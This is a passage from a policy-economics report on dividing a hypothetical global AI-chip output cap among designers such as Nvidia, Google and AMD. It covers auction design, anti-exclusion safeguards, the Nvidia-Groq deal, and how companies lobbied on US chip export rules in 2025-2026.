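This could make sense for Nvidia if the rival then leaves the market, which may happen if sales of 10 units can't pay for the rival's next chip design. Nvidia would then be the only bidder for 20 units that are worth 600 a year to it. Salop (2005), in *Anticompetitive Overbuying by Power Buyers*, calls this predatory overbuying, in which a company buys too much of an input until competing buyers leave or shrink, then gets the input cheaply. He distinguishes it from overbuying meant to raise rivals' costs, which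 can also give the buyer power over the price of the final product.

The plan fails if investors keep the rival in business or another designer takes its place. Google would be almost impossible to remove this way, since it can fund TPU development from its other businesses. A start-up with one product and a year of cash would be much more vulnerable. Governments could set a minimum auction price of 40, which would take away Nvidia's reward for being the only bidder, although the 20 units might then go unsold.

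Montero doubts that trading data would clearly reveal a company's wish to harm its rivals. In his numerical example, a large company with power in both the permit and product markets also cuts its own output, which frees permits, and it trades exactly as much as it would have anyway. He says this result depends partly on the numbers he chose. The example is also a weak guide to chips, because a polluter can free permits by cleaning up, while a chipmaker can free quota only by making fewer chips.

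Hintermann (2011), in *Market Power, Permit Allocation and Efficiency in Emission Permit Markets*, shows that a dominant company with power in both the permit market and its product market may want to inflate the permit price, even if it received fewer free permits than it would use under competition. He finds that the largest German, British and Nordic electricity generators received enough free permits to have this motive. Generators gain because expensive permits raise the price of electricity. A chip designer would gain less, because the total number of chips, and so their general price level, would stay the same as long as companies used the whole quota.

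### Auctioning the whole cap

If governments gave no free quota, designers would have to bid for the right to make chips. In a uniform-price auction, each bidder states how many units it wants at each price. The regulator finds the price at which bids add up to the cap, and every winner pays that price.

If quota sold for its scarcity rent of $8,000 per H100-equivalent, a cap of ten million would bring the public $80 billion a year. The price could go higher, because a designer without quota earns nothing and so might also bid its ordinary margin. In the invented market with a cap of 60 units, the margin is 40 per unit, of which 20 is scarcity rent. If the quota price reached 40, governments would collect 2,400 and designers would have nothing left to pay for research. If the price were 20 and Nvidia won 36 units, Nvidia would earn 720, compared with 1,200 without a cap.

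Real designers have different margins, so the least profitable winner would largely set the price. Nvidia could earn more per chip than that company and keep the difference. It would probably also win most of the quota if buyers continued to pay the most for its chips. An auction would remove the advantage of a good base period, but designers with popular products would still benefit from them.

Google might still be able to match Nvidia's bids. At the price and margin given earlier, Nvidia earns about $18,750 on an H100 that sells for $25,000. Google pays around $4,500 for the same computing capacity in TPU v6e chips, so it saves about $20,500 for each H100 it does not have to buy. If Google considered TPU computing 7 percent less useful than Nvidia's, the two companies would bid the same amount. These are prices for older chips before any cap, but they suggest that Google could win a lot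 of quota for its own data centres. Google would find it harder to outbid Nvidia for quota on chips to sell or rent to customers whose software runs on GPUs.

#### How a large bidder can lower the price

Nvidia could also hold down the auction price by bidding for fewer permits than it wants. Montero describes an extreme version, in which the large company skips the auction and buys its permits from the winners afterwards. In the case with one rival, Nvidia would earn 800 if it bid honestly for 40 units at a price of 40. If it skipped the auction and later bought about 27 units at a price of 27, it would earn 1,067. Other bidders would expect this and pay no more than 27 at the auction, so governments would lose a third of their revenue.

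Montero's solution refunds part of each winner's payment, so that the winner ends up paying only what its quota would have been worth to the other bidders. In the example, Nvidia would win 40 units, pay 1,600 and get 800 back. The rival would pay 800 and get 200 back. Honest bidding would then be the best strategy for both, and the method works even if bidders collude.

If governments auctioned chip quotas with partial refunds, they would have to explain why the largest company gets half its money back and a smaller one only a quarter. The refund also would not stop Nvidia from buying quota to exclude others, because if it expected to profit from a rival's exit, its honest bid would include that profit.

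#### Giving the money back

How much designers gain or lose from an auction depends on who gets the revenue. If governments returned it in proportion to past output, designers would be in much the same financial position as if they had received free, tradable quotas. Nvidia would pay for every unit of quota it used and receive about 65 percent of the proceeds, even if it made fewer chips.

In the invented market, the earlier break-even quotas convert directly into shares of the auction revenue. If quota cost 40, Nvidia would need half the revenue to be as well off as without the cap, Google would need a third, and AMD and the smaller designers as a group would need a twelfth each. Those shares add up to the whole 2,400, so governments could keep some of the money only if at least one company was worse off than without the cap.

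A refund based on current output would achieve very little. If designers got $5,000 back for each H100-equivalent they made, they would bid $5,000 more for the right to make it, and governments would collect the extra money and then return it.

Auction revenue could also go to people and companies that do not design chips. Montero mentions the common argument that governments can use auction income to cut taxes that discourage work or investment. Governments could also compensate chip buyers, which would help Microsoft and Meta far more than any quota based on their own output. But a subsidy for each chip purchased would mostly raise chip prices, because the number of chips could not increase. Compensation would have to be a fixed sum independent of new purchases.

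#### Helping start-ups bid

A start-up would have to buy quota before it had any income from its chips. A quota of 25,000 H100-equivalents at $8,000 each would cost $200 million, on top of perhaps $500 million to design the chip. Nvidia could pay for the same quota with a few hours of revenue. An auction would therefore exclude many newcomers in practice, even though they could legally bid.

Governments could let start-ups pay for quota in instalments, but a start-up that goes bankrupt could leave its quota tied up in a legal dispute. In 1996 the US Federal Communications Commission let small companies pay for mobile-phone licences over several years. NextWave won licences for $4.7 billion and filed for bankruptcy protection in 1998, and the legal dispute over the licences lasted for years. For chips, the regulator could instead ask for payment when the foundry delivers each batch and take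 back quota for batches the start-up doesn't order, so that a bankruptcy would tie up a few months of quota at most.

Discounts for small bidders can also benefit large companies. In 2015 the FCC refused $3.3 billion in discounts to two small companies because it found that the satellite company Dish controlled them. Nvidia could fund a start-up's bids in a similar way, so discounts would also need the ownership tests discussed for a newcomer reserve. A discount is still more flexible than a reserve, because a start-up with a good chip could bid for as much quota as it could use.

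### Limits on holding and transferring quota

#### Holding limits

The most direct safeguard is a limit on how much of the cap one company may hold. In the case with one rival, a limit of 45 units would let Nvidia buy only 5 of the 20 units at auction. The rival would keep 15, which might be enough to pay for its next chip. A limit far below Nvidia's current share would cause more trouble. A 30 percent limit, for example, would force Nvidia to give up over half its output, even if buyers did not want the replacement chips. A better rule would let Nvidia keep its initial quota but require approval for any net purchase above it. The regulator would have to count quota held by companies that Nvidia controls, and options to buy quota later.

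#### Use-it-or-lose-it rules

Governments could take back quota that a designer leaves unused, as happens with airport slots. In a presentation published by the US Justice Department, Salop lists "warehousing" inputs (buying them and storing them unused) among the purchases that raise the greatest concern. A use-it-or-lose-it rule would guard against this with little downside. But under a tight cap, designers would have little reason to leave quota idle, and a rival suffers just as much if Nvidia buys the quota and uses it. The rule would not prevent this more likely kind of exclusion.

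It should also stop designers from saving quota for later years. Montero gives an example with one large polluter, many small ones and permits that companies can store. If the large polluter starts with all the permits, it sells them slowly, and the initial price is 55 percent above the competitive level. If it starts with none, it can push the price down by only about 4 percent, because the small companies know that permits will gain value and won't sell them cheaply. Storage therefore helps a large seller much more than a large buyer. Quotas that expire every year would deny Nvidia that advantage.

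#### Bans on resale by newcomers

The EPA's temporary ban on quota sales by newcomers to the HFC market would make sense for free chip quotas too, since a newcomer could otherwise collect $200 million a year by selling its quota, without making anything. The ban makes less sense when a start-up has bought its quota at auction, because it has already paid the market price.

A ban also leaves quota with companies that fail. If a start-up's chip does not work, nobody gains from keeping its quota from other designers. The regulator could take the quota back and offer it to the next newcomer. The failed company would get no money, but the chips would still get made.

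#### The 5 percent surrendered on HFC transfers

Established HFC companies may sell their allowances, but a seller gives up an additional 5 percent of the amount it transfers. A company that sells 100 allowances has 105 deducted from its account. The extra five are canceled, so each trade slightly lowers the total that companies can produce or import. Congress required transfers to lead to a greater reduction than would have happened without them.

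For chips, this would work like a tax on trade. If quota cost $8,000 per H100-equivalent, the seller would give up another $400 worth of quota with each unit sold. Designers would skip trades that gained them less than about 5 percent. A sale of 100,000 units would remove 5,000 from the cap, which supporters of a lower total might welcome.

The surrender requirement is a weak safeguard against Nvidia. If Nvidia bought the 10 units in the earlier example from other designers instead of at auction, the requirement would add about 25 to a cost of 500, while the rival's exit could be worth hundreds a year to Nvidia. The requirement would discourage many ordinary trades, including those that correct an outdated split, but would hardly affect a purchase meant to exclude a competitor. A public exchange with visible prices would help more, since the wide price spread in California made it easier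 for generators to buy at high prices.

### Nvidia's deal with Groq

All these rules cover transfers of quota, but a large designer can take over most of what makes a newcomer valuable without buying the company or its quota, as Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq shows. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced a $17 billion deal in December 2025 for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's chip technology. Nvidia also hired several Groq executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq* lists Sunny Madra among those hired and reports that Groq still operates independently.

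The US Justice Department began investigating soon after the announcement whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust review, and it has sent the company a formal request for information. Reuters, citing the New York Times, reports that the department could fine Nvidia but probably won't try to undo the deal. The investigation doesn't prove that Nvidia intended to avoid review. Nvidia says the deal shows the American system promoting innovation and rewarding entrepreneurs. The licence is also non-exclusive, so Groq can still license its technology to others.

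Two former Groq stockholders have sued the company's directors and a former officer in Delaware. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* reports their claim that Groq handed its technology and engineers to Nvidia, in a deal worth roughly $20 billion, without a stockholder vote or a proper attempt to get the best price. They complain that Groq's owners received too little, and a court could decide the case without considering whether customers lost a competitor.

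Under a cap, a company in Groq's position might still hold its quota after such a deal but have too few engineers to design another chip. A resale ban would not apply, because the company would not have sold its quota. The quota's value would also be too small to discourage a buyer. Nvidia agreed to pay $17 billion for Groq's technology and staff, 85 times what a newcomer's 25,000 units would be worth in a year.

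If a company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff, a quota law could treat the deal as a transfer that needs the regulator's approval. If the start-up then had no chip of its own to make, its quota would go back to the reserve. This rule would make chip start-ups less attractive to investors, who fund them partly for the chance of selling to a large company. A reasonable compromise would be to allow the deal but return the quota. Nvidia could still pay for the technology, but it would have to make the resulting chips within its own quota.

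## Which designers would back or resist a cap under each split

A designer gains from a cap if its quota is above its break-even quota. In the invented market, a split by past output puts Nvidia and AMD above that level and Google well below it. Under a split that favours growing companies, Nvidia loses and Google comes close to breaking even. The closest real tests are three US limits on chip sales, and companies' positions on them only partly match these predictions.

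### The splits compared

In the table, governments cap output at 60 units, down from 100, and the price rises from 30 to 50. The numbers in brackets show how far each quota is above or below the designer's break-even quota. The split favouring rivals cuts Nvidia's share of output from 60 to 40 percent and raises everyone else's share by half. It represents rules that reward growth, such as quotas based on booked capacity.

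| Split of the 60 units | Nvidia | Google | AMD | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Break-even quotas* | *30* | *20* | *5* | *5* |
| Past output | 36 (+6) | 12 (−8) | 6 (+1) | 6 (+1) |
| Past output, after a 5 percent reserve for newcomers | 34.2 (+4.2) | 11.4 (−8.6) | 5.7 (+0.7) | 5.7 (+0.7) |
| Split favouring rivals | 24 (−6) | 18 (−2) | 9 (+4) | 9 (+4) |
| TSMC fills existing contracts first | 48 (+18) | 10 (−10) | 2 (−3) | 0 (−5) |

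The break-even quotas use up the whole cap, so if one designer gets more than it needs to break even, another must get less. Each unit earns a margin of 40, so the six extra units Nvidia gets under the past-output split are worth 240 a year, and Google's shortfall of eight units costs it 320. Every designer breaks even under the split in the first row, and every other split leaves at least one worse off. But governments would find the first-row split hard to defend, because Google would get a third of the cap after making a fifth of the chips.

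Under the past-output split, governments could reserve a sixth of the cap for newcomers, a fairly generous share, and Nvidia, AMD and the smaller designers would all still break even. Google would fall even further behind.

An auction would hurt every designer unless governments returned the money. If all designers had the same costs, quota sold for its full scarcity rent of 20, and everyone's output fell by 40 percent, Nvidia would lose 480 a year, AMD would lose 80, and the smaller designers would lose 80 in total. Google would lose 560, because it would pay for quota and still have too few chips for its data centres.

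### If AMD expects to double its sales

The table assumes that without a cap, every designer would keep making as many chips as it does today. If AMD instead expects to double its sales, its break-even quota doubles to 10 units and the designers together need 65, so no split of 60 can satisfy them all. Even the split favouring rivals gives AMD only 9.

The total reaches 65 because the designers' plans can't all come true at the same price. If AMD took its ten additional sales from Nvidia, Nvidia would make only 50 units without the cap and would need 25 to break even, which would bring the total back to 60. If the ten sales came from new buyers instead, the added demand would raise the price under the cap to 55. Each unit of quota would then earn more, so the designers would need only about 59 units in all.

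Each company uses its own forecast to decide whether to support a cap. Nvidia would be unlikely to accept a smaller quota just because AMD predicts that it will take Nvidia's customers.

### What each designer would probably do

#### Nvidia

Nvidia has the most to gain from a past-output split, but only if the cap does not prevent too much growth. In the invented market, a seller with a past-output quota earns as much as it would from 20 percent growth without a cap, so it loses if it expected to grow faster. If demand for all designers' chips grows at the same rate, that threshold rises to 50 percent because the price under the cap rises too.

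Nvidia's forecast of 70 percent growth is above both thresholds, but it is for revenue. The forecast cited earlier for shipments of GPUs sold on the open market is 16.1 percent growth in 2026, which is below both. Nvidia might therefore accept a cap that counts chips, since much of its growth comes from selling more powerful and expensive ones. A cap in H100-equivalents would also restrict that growth, so Nvidia would have more reason to resist it.

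Nvidia would almost certainly resist an auction or a split that favoured its rivals. It might like it best if governments set only the total and let TSMC divide it, at least while Nvidia's existing supply contracts lasted.

#### AMD

If AMD expected no growth, it would gain from any free split in the table except one based on existing contracts. With a quota of 9 units, it would gain as long as it expected to grow by less than 80 percent. But AMD forecasts faster growth than that for the whole company, and its accelerator business may grow faster still. So AMD would probably oppose a cap unless its quota reflected expected growth as well as past sales.

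Each sale is also worth more to AMD than the break-even test shows, because customers who buy its accelerators adapt their software to them, which makes the next sale easier. AMD would earn more on each chip if a quota held it at its current size, but it would lose the chance to win over customers who now use Nvidia's software.

#### Google

Google's position depends on how much of the increase in chip costs it can pass on to its cloud customers. To break even, it would have to pass on 80 percent of the increase under the past-output split, but only 20 percent under the split favouring rivals. If it passed on the full increase for the half of its capacity that serves cloud customers, it would lose 120 a year under the past-output split and gain 120 a year under the split favouring rivals.

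Cloud customers could therefore make a cap acceptable to all the designers by covering part of Google's loss as a user. If they covered half, Google would need only 15 units to break even, and the designers together would need 55. Governments could then divide the remaining five units so that every designer gained. If AMD expected to double its sales, those five units would just cover its needs.

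#### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

Suppose a company like Amazon would use 10 units without the cap, making 5 and buying 5, but only 6 under the cap. It would need a quota of 6.5 units to break even, more than it made before, but a split based on past output would give it 3. It could still break even by passing seven-eighths of its added costs on to cloud customers, which might be possible during a severe shortage but would be hard to rely on.

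Microsoft and Meta make so few chips that no split based on output would help them much. They would probably oppose a cap under any of these splits. To win their support, governments would have to guarantee them access to chips or pay them compensation.

#### Start-ups

A start-up without a quota can't have its chip made, so it would oppose any split without a reserve or affordable quota. A reserve would win over only some start-ups. At the margins used earlier, $20,000 per chip without a cap and $28,000 with one, a start-up with a quota of 25,000 chips earns as much as it would from selling 35,000 without a cap. It gains from the cap if it had expected to sell fewer than 35,000.

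Investors often hope for much more. Suppose a start-up has a one-in-ten chance of selling 500,000 chips a year and will otherwise fail. Its expected gross profit is $1 billion a year without a cap, but $70 million with the same odds and a quota of 25,000 chips. Start-ups with modest plans might back a cap with a reserve, while the most ambitious would oppose it. A start-up whose chips fell outside the legal definition of an accelerator could support even a very tight cap.

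#### Chinese designers

The Chinese government's position would matter more than Huawei's or Cambricon's. A split based on past output, measured in H100-equivalents, would give Huawei about 4 percent, or 400,000 a year under a cap of ten million. McGuire estimates in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that a million H200s would add 250 percent to the AI computing power China could install in 2026 with domestic chips alone. Those domestic chips would therefore equal about 400,000 H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. Such a split would let Chinese designers keep roughly their 2026 output but not catch up with the American companies, so Beijing would be unlikely to agree to it.

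Huawei would gain from a cap if its quota exceeded the number of chips Chinese factories could make for it, because the cap would then limit only its foreign competitors. But a deal might also require Washington to lift its export restrictions, which have helped Huawei at home. By August 2026 domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). If the restrictions were lifted, Huawei might have to compete with Nvidia for Chinese customers again.

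### Opposing the cap and competing for a share

A designer compares a cap with having no cap until the cap looks certain, and then compares one split with another. Google might then campaign for 18 units instead of 12, a difference worth 240 a year, even though it would prefer no cap to either. The trade associations that defended the EPA's division of refrigerant allowances were in a similar position, because Congress had already set the total.

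Uncertainty about the split can also turn a company that might gain into an opponent. Nvidia would gain 240 a year from the past-output split and lose 480 from an auction at a quota price of 20. If it thought the chance of an auction was greater than one in three, it would do better to oppose the whole law. If governments set the total first and left the formula for later, as Congress did with refrigerants, Nvidia would have to take a position before it knew which split it would get. Governments that wanted its support would do better to put the formula in the law, though this would give Google and the large buyers a clear reason to oppose the law.

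### What limits on chip sales can show

The three US measures below limited where chips could go or who could buy them first, but not how many chips TSMC could make. When demand exceeded supply, Nvidia could often find other buyers for chips it could not sell in a restricted country, but it could not expect the higher prices that a worldwide shortage would bring. A seller might therefore oppose all three measures and still gain from an output cap.

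Companies also argued that restricted countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. That objection would be strong against limits imposed by the United States alone, but weak against a worldwide cap that also limited Huawei. The companies' behaviour as chip buyers is more useful evidence, because buyers would need to secure scarce chips under an output cap too.

### The AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, a week before leaving office. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, explain that the framework divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips fairly freely, while China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. Buyers in each remaining country could together import about 50,000 H100-equivalents between 2025 and 2027,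 or twice that if their government signed an agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents per customer each year did not count toward that limit.

Large cloud companies could avoid these country limits by qualifying as trusted operators. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allied countries, and could place no more than 7 percent in any single country in the middle group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Seven percent of Google's capacity at the end of 2025 would have been about 350,000 H100-equivalents, seven times the standard limit shared by other buyers in the same country.

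Patel and colleagues called this regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They thought Oracle would lose the most, because it already had far too much of its capacity in the middle group to meet the conditions. Oracle's response fits that analysis. In *America Last?*, its executive vice president, Glueck (2025), attacked the rule as "arbitrary market allocation" and complained that a company could earn the right to export more chips by installing more at home for any purpose, even gaming.

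Microsoft opposed the quantity limits too, although the rule would have restricted many of its competitors more. Fortune (2025), citing the New York Times, reported that Microsoft had lobbied against the rule alongside Nvidia and Oracle. In February, Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025) asked the new administration to remove the limits but keep the security standards for data centres. Microsoft's customers in the middle group worried that they would be unable to buy enough computing capacity. Patel and colleagues found that Microsoft's planned data centres in Malaysia would bring it up to the limit for one country.

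Microsoft's position supports the prediction that large chip users would dislike a cap even if it gave them an advantage over smaller rivals. It also shows that a company can oppose a limit while trying to keep the parts of a rule that suit it, such as strict security standards, which large operators can probably meet more easily than small ones.

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, said in a statement that the administration was trying to "rig market outcomes and stifle competition". It was easy for Nvidia to object, because the rule limited its customers and gave it no quota. Patel and colleagues expected that total chip shipments might hardly fall, since cloud companies could build more in the United States and allied countries, so Nvidia had little prospect of a higher margin to make up for the restrictions. Its objection to governments deciding who wins would also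 apply to quotas, but a split based on past output would benefit Nvidia most.

In May 2025 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, warned a Senate committee about export restrictions, even though they would also have limited Nvidia. She said other technologies would take over if the rest of the world could not fully adopt American ones, according to TechTarget's *Trump targets AI diffusion rule as big tech talks AI race*. The AI diffusion rule would have restricted AMD's customers too, without reserving any sales for AMD, so her testimony is weak evidence of how AMD would respond to a split that raised its share.

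Industry trade groups also opposed the rule. CFO Brew reported that the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association said the rule would give up important markets to competitors. The president of the Information Technology Industry Council asked Congress to overturn the rule if the Trump administration did not.

ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, objected that a company could not know whether its next sale would push a country over the limit unless some agency added up every company's sales. Designer quotas would avoid much of this problem, since Nvidia could count its own output without knowing AMD's. The objection would still apply if governments set only a national or worldwide total.

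The opponents won two days before companies had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace it, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime.

### The GAIN AI Act

Later in 2025, some of Nvidia's largest customers supported a limit on its sales. The proposed GAIN AI Act would have required chip companies to meet American demand before shipping to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Microsoft supported the bill publicly, and officials at Amazon's cloud business told Senate staff privately that they did too, according to Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*, a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Google and Meta took no position. Anthropic also backed the bill, while Nvidia warned that it would interfere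 unnecessarily with the market, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*.

Amazon and Microsoft acted here as buyers who wanted to get chips before Chinese companies did. Although both design their own accelerators, they did not side with Nvidia against limits on chip sales. Under an output cap, they would have good reason to ask for a similar guarantee, such as a rule that part of each designer's quota must go to American customers.

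The bill's corporate backers may have wanted an export exemption as much as better access to chips. investingLive (2025) reported that they favoured a clause that would let "trusted entities" export chips without a government licence. Such a clause would make it easier for a large cloud company to build data centres abroad.

Nvidia's opposition is harder to explain with the break-even test. If American buyers would take every chip at the same price, selling to them first costs Nvidia nothing in the short run. But CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* pointed out that the bill also covered older chips designed to comply with earlier export restrictions. American buyers had much less use for those. Nvidia may also have wanted to keep its Chinese customers and decide for itself whom to supply. A designer with these aims might resist a cap even if it raised this year's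 profit.

Google may have stayed silent for several reasons. It needed Nvidia's chips less than Microsoft did, and it was beginning to sell its own chips to outsiders, so the same restrictions might have applied to those sales. That would fit Google's mixed position in the break-even calculations, but silence is very weak evidence.

The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill, but the House version had nothing comparable. Congress left it out of the final bill in December 2025. White House officials had told the proposal's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, that it would make little difference because the Commerce Department already controlled chip exports.

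### Limits on chip sales to China

The Commerce Department soon adopted a similar idea for sales to China. On 13 January 2026 its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X case by case (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). McGuire notes that sellers had to certify that exports would not delay any American orders, a condition drawn heavily from the GAIN AI Act.

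The rule limiting chip sales to China to 50 percent of US sales works like a small quota based on past output. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that the Commerce Department compares a company's China sales of a model with its US sales of the same model since launch. Analysts cited by McGuire estimate that Nvidia had sold around 2 million H200s in the United States, which would allow it to sell about a million to China. AMD would be allowed to sell far fewer chips there because few customers wanted its MI325X.

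Under the licences, AMD got a much larger share than that formula would suggest. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) announced the release of both companies' confidential licence records. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips and received approval for just over a quarter of them. The table covers the buyers EconoTimes names, which account for about two-thirds of the approved total, and groups subsidiaries with their parent companies.

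| Chinese buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |
| Total | 272,000 | 300,000 |

According to earlier news reports, Washington would count Nvidia's and AMD's chips towards a single limit for each Chinese buyer. A shared limit of 75,000 chips would make the two companies compete for each buyer's allowance, as designers would compete for shares of an output cap. But ByteDance and Tencent each got approval for 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. Both AMD licences went to subsidiaries with different names, so officials may have applied the limit to each legal entity instead of the whole group. A quota law would need to apply its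 limits to whole groups, or designers and buyers could use subsidiaries to multiply their allowances.

AMD probably could not have used all its licences. If the 300,000 chips were all MI325Xs, AMD would have needed to sell 600,000 of them in the United States to stay within the 50 percent limit. Epoch AI's estimates imply that AMD sold about 460,000 accelerators of all kinds worldwide in 2025. AMD's many approvals are therefore poor evidence that the limits favoured it over Nvidia.

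Few of the approved chips reached China at first. The records mark the transactions as approved but not shipped, and in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone there, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. Beijing was also deciding case by case which H200 imports to allow. A company can win a political fight over a sales limit and still sell little if the importing country's government does not want its chips. Nvidia would be less exposed to this problem under a worldwide cap because it could use its quota for customers anywhere.

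Nvidia then gave up the China sales it had fought for. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to October 2026, about 2 percent of its revenue. In November it said it was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia could give up this business at little cost because demand elsewhere was far above supply, but cutting its total output would be a much bigger sacrifice.

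Nvidia halted H200 chip sales to China days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive and left the board. He and President Trump had arranged the sales, with the US government collecting a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In April Huang had said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". His interim successor, Colette Kress, announced the halt on 17 November, and Nvidia created a board committee on national security policy and export controls the same day.

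The change of leadership may not fully explain the reversal, since Washington had issued new export rules the day before. But Huang's arguments for selling as widely as possible are no longer a reliable guide to Nvidia's response to a cap, and a permanent successor could change the company's position again.
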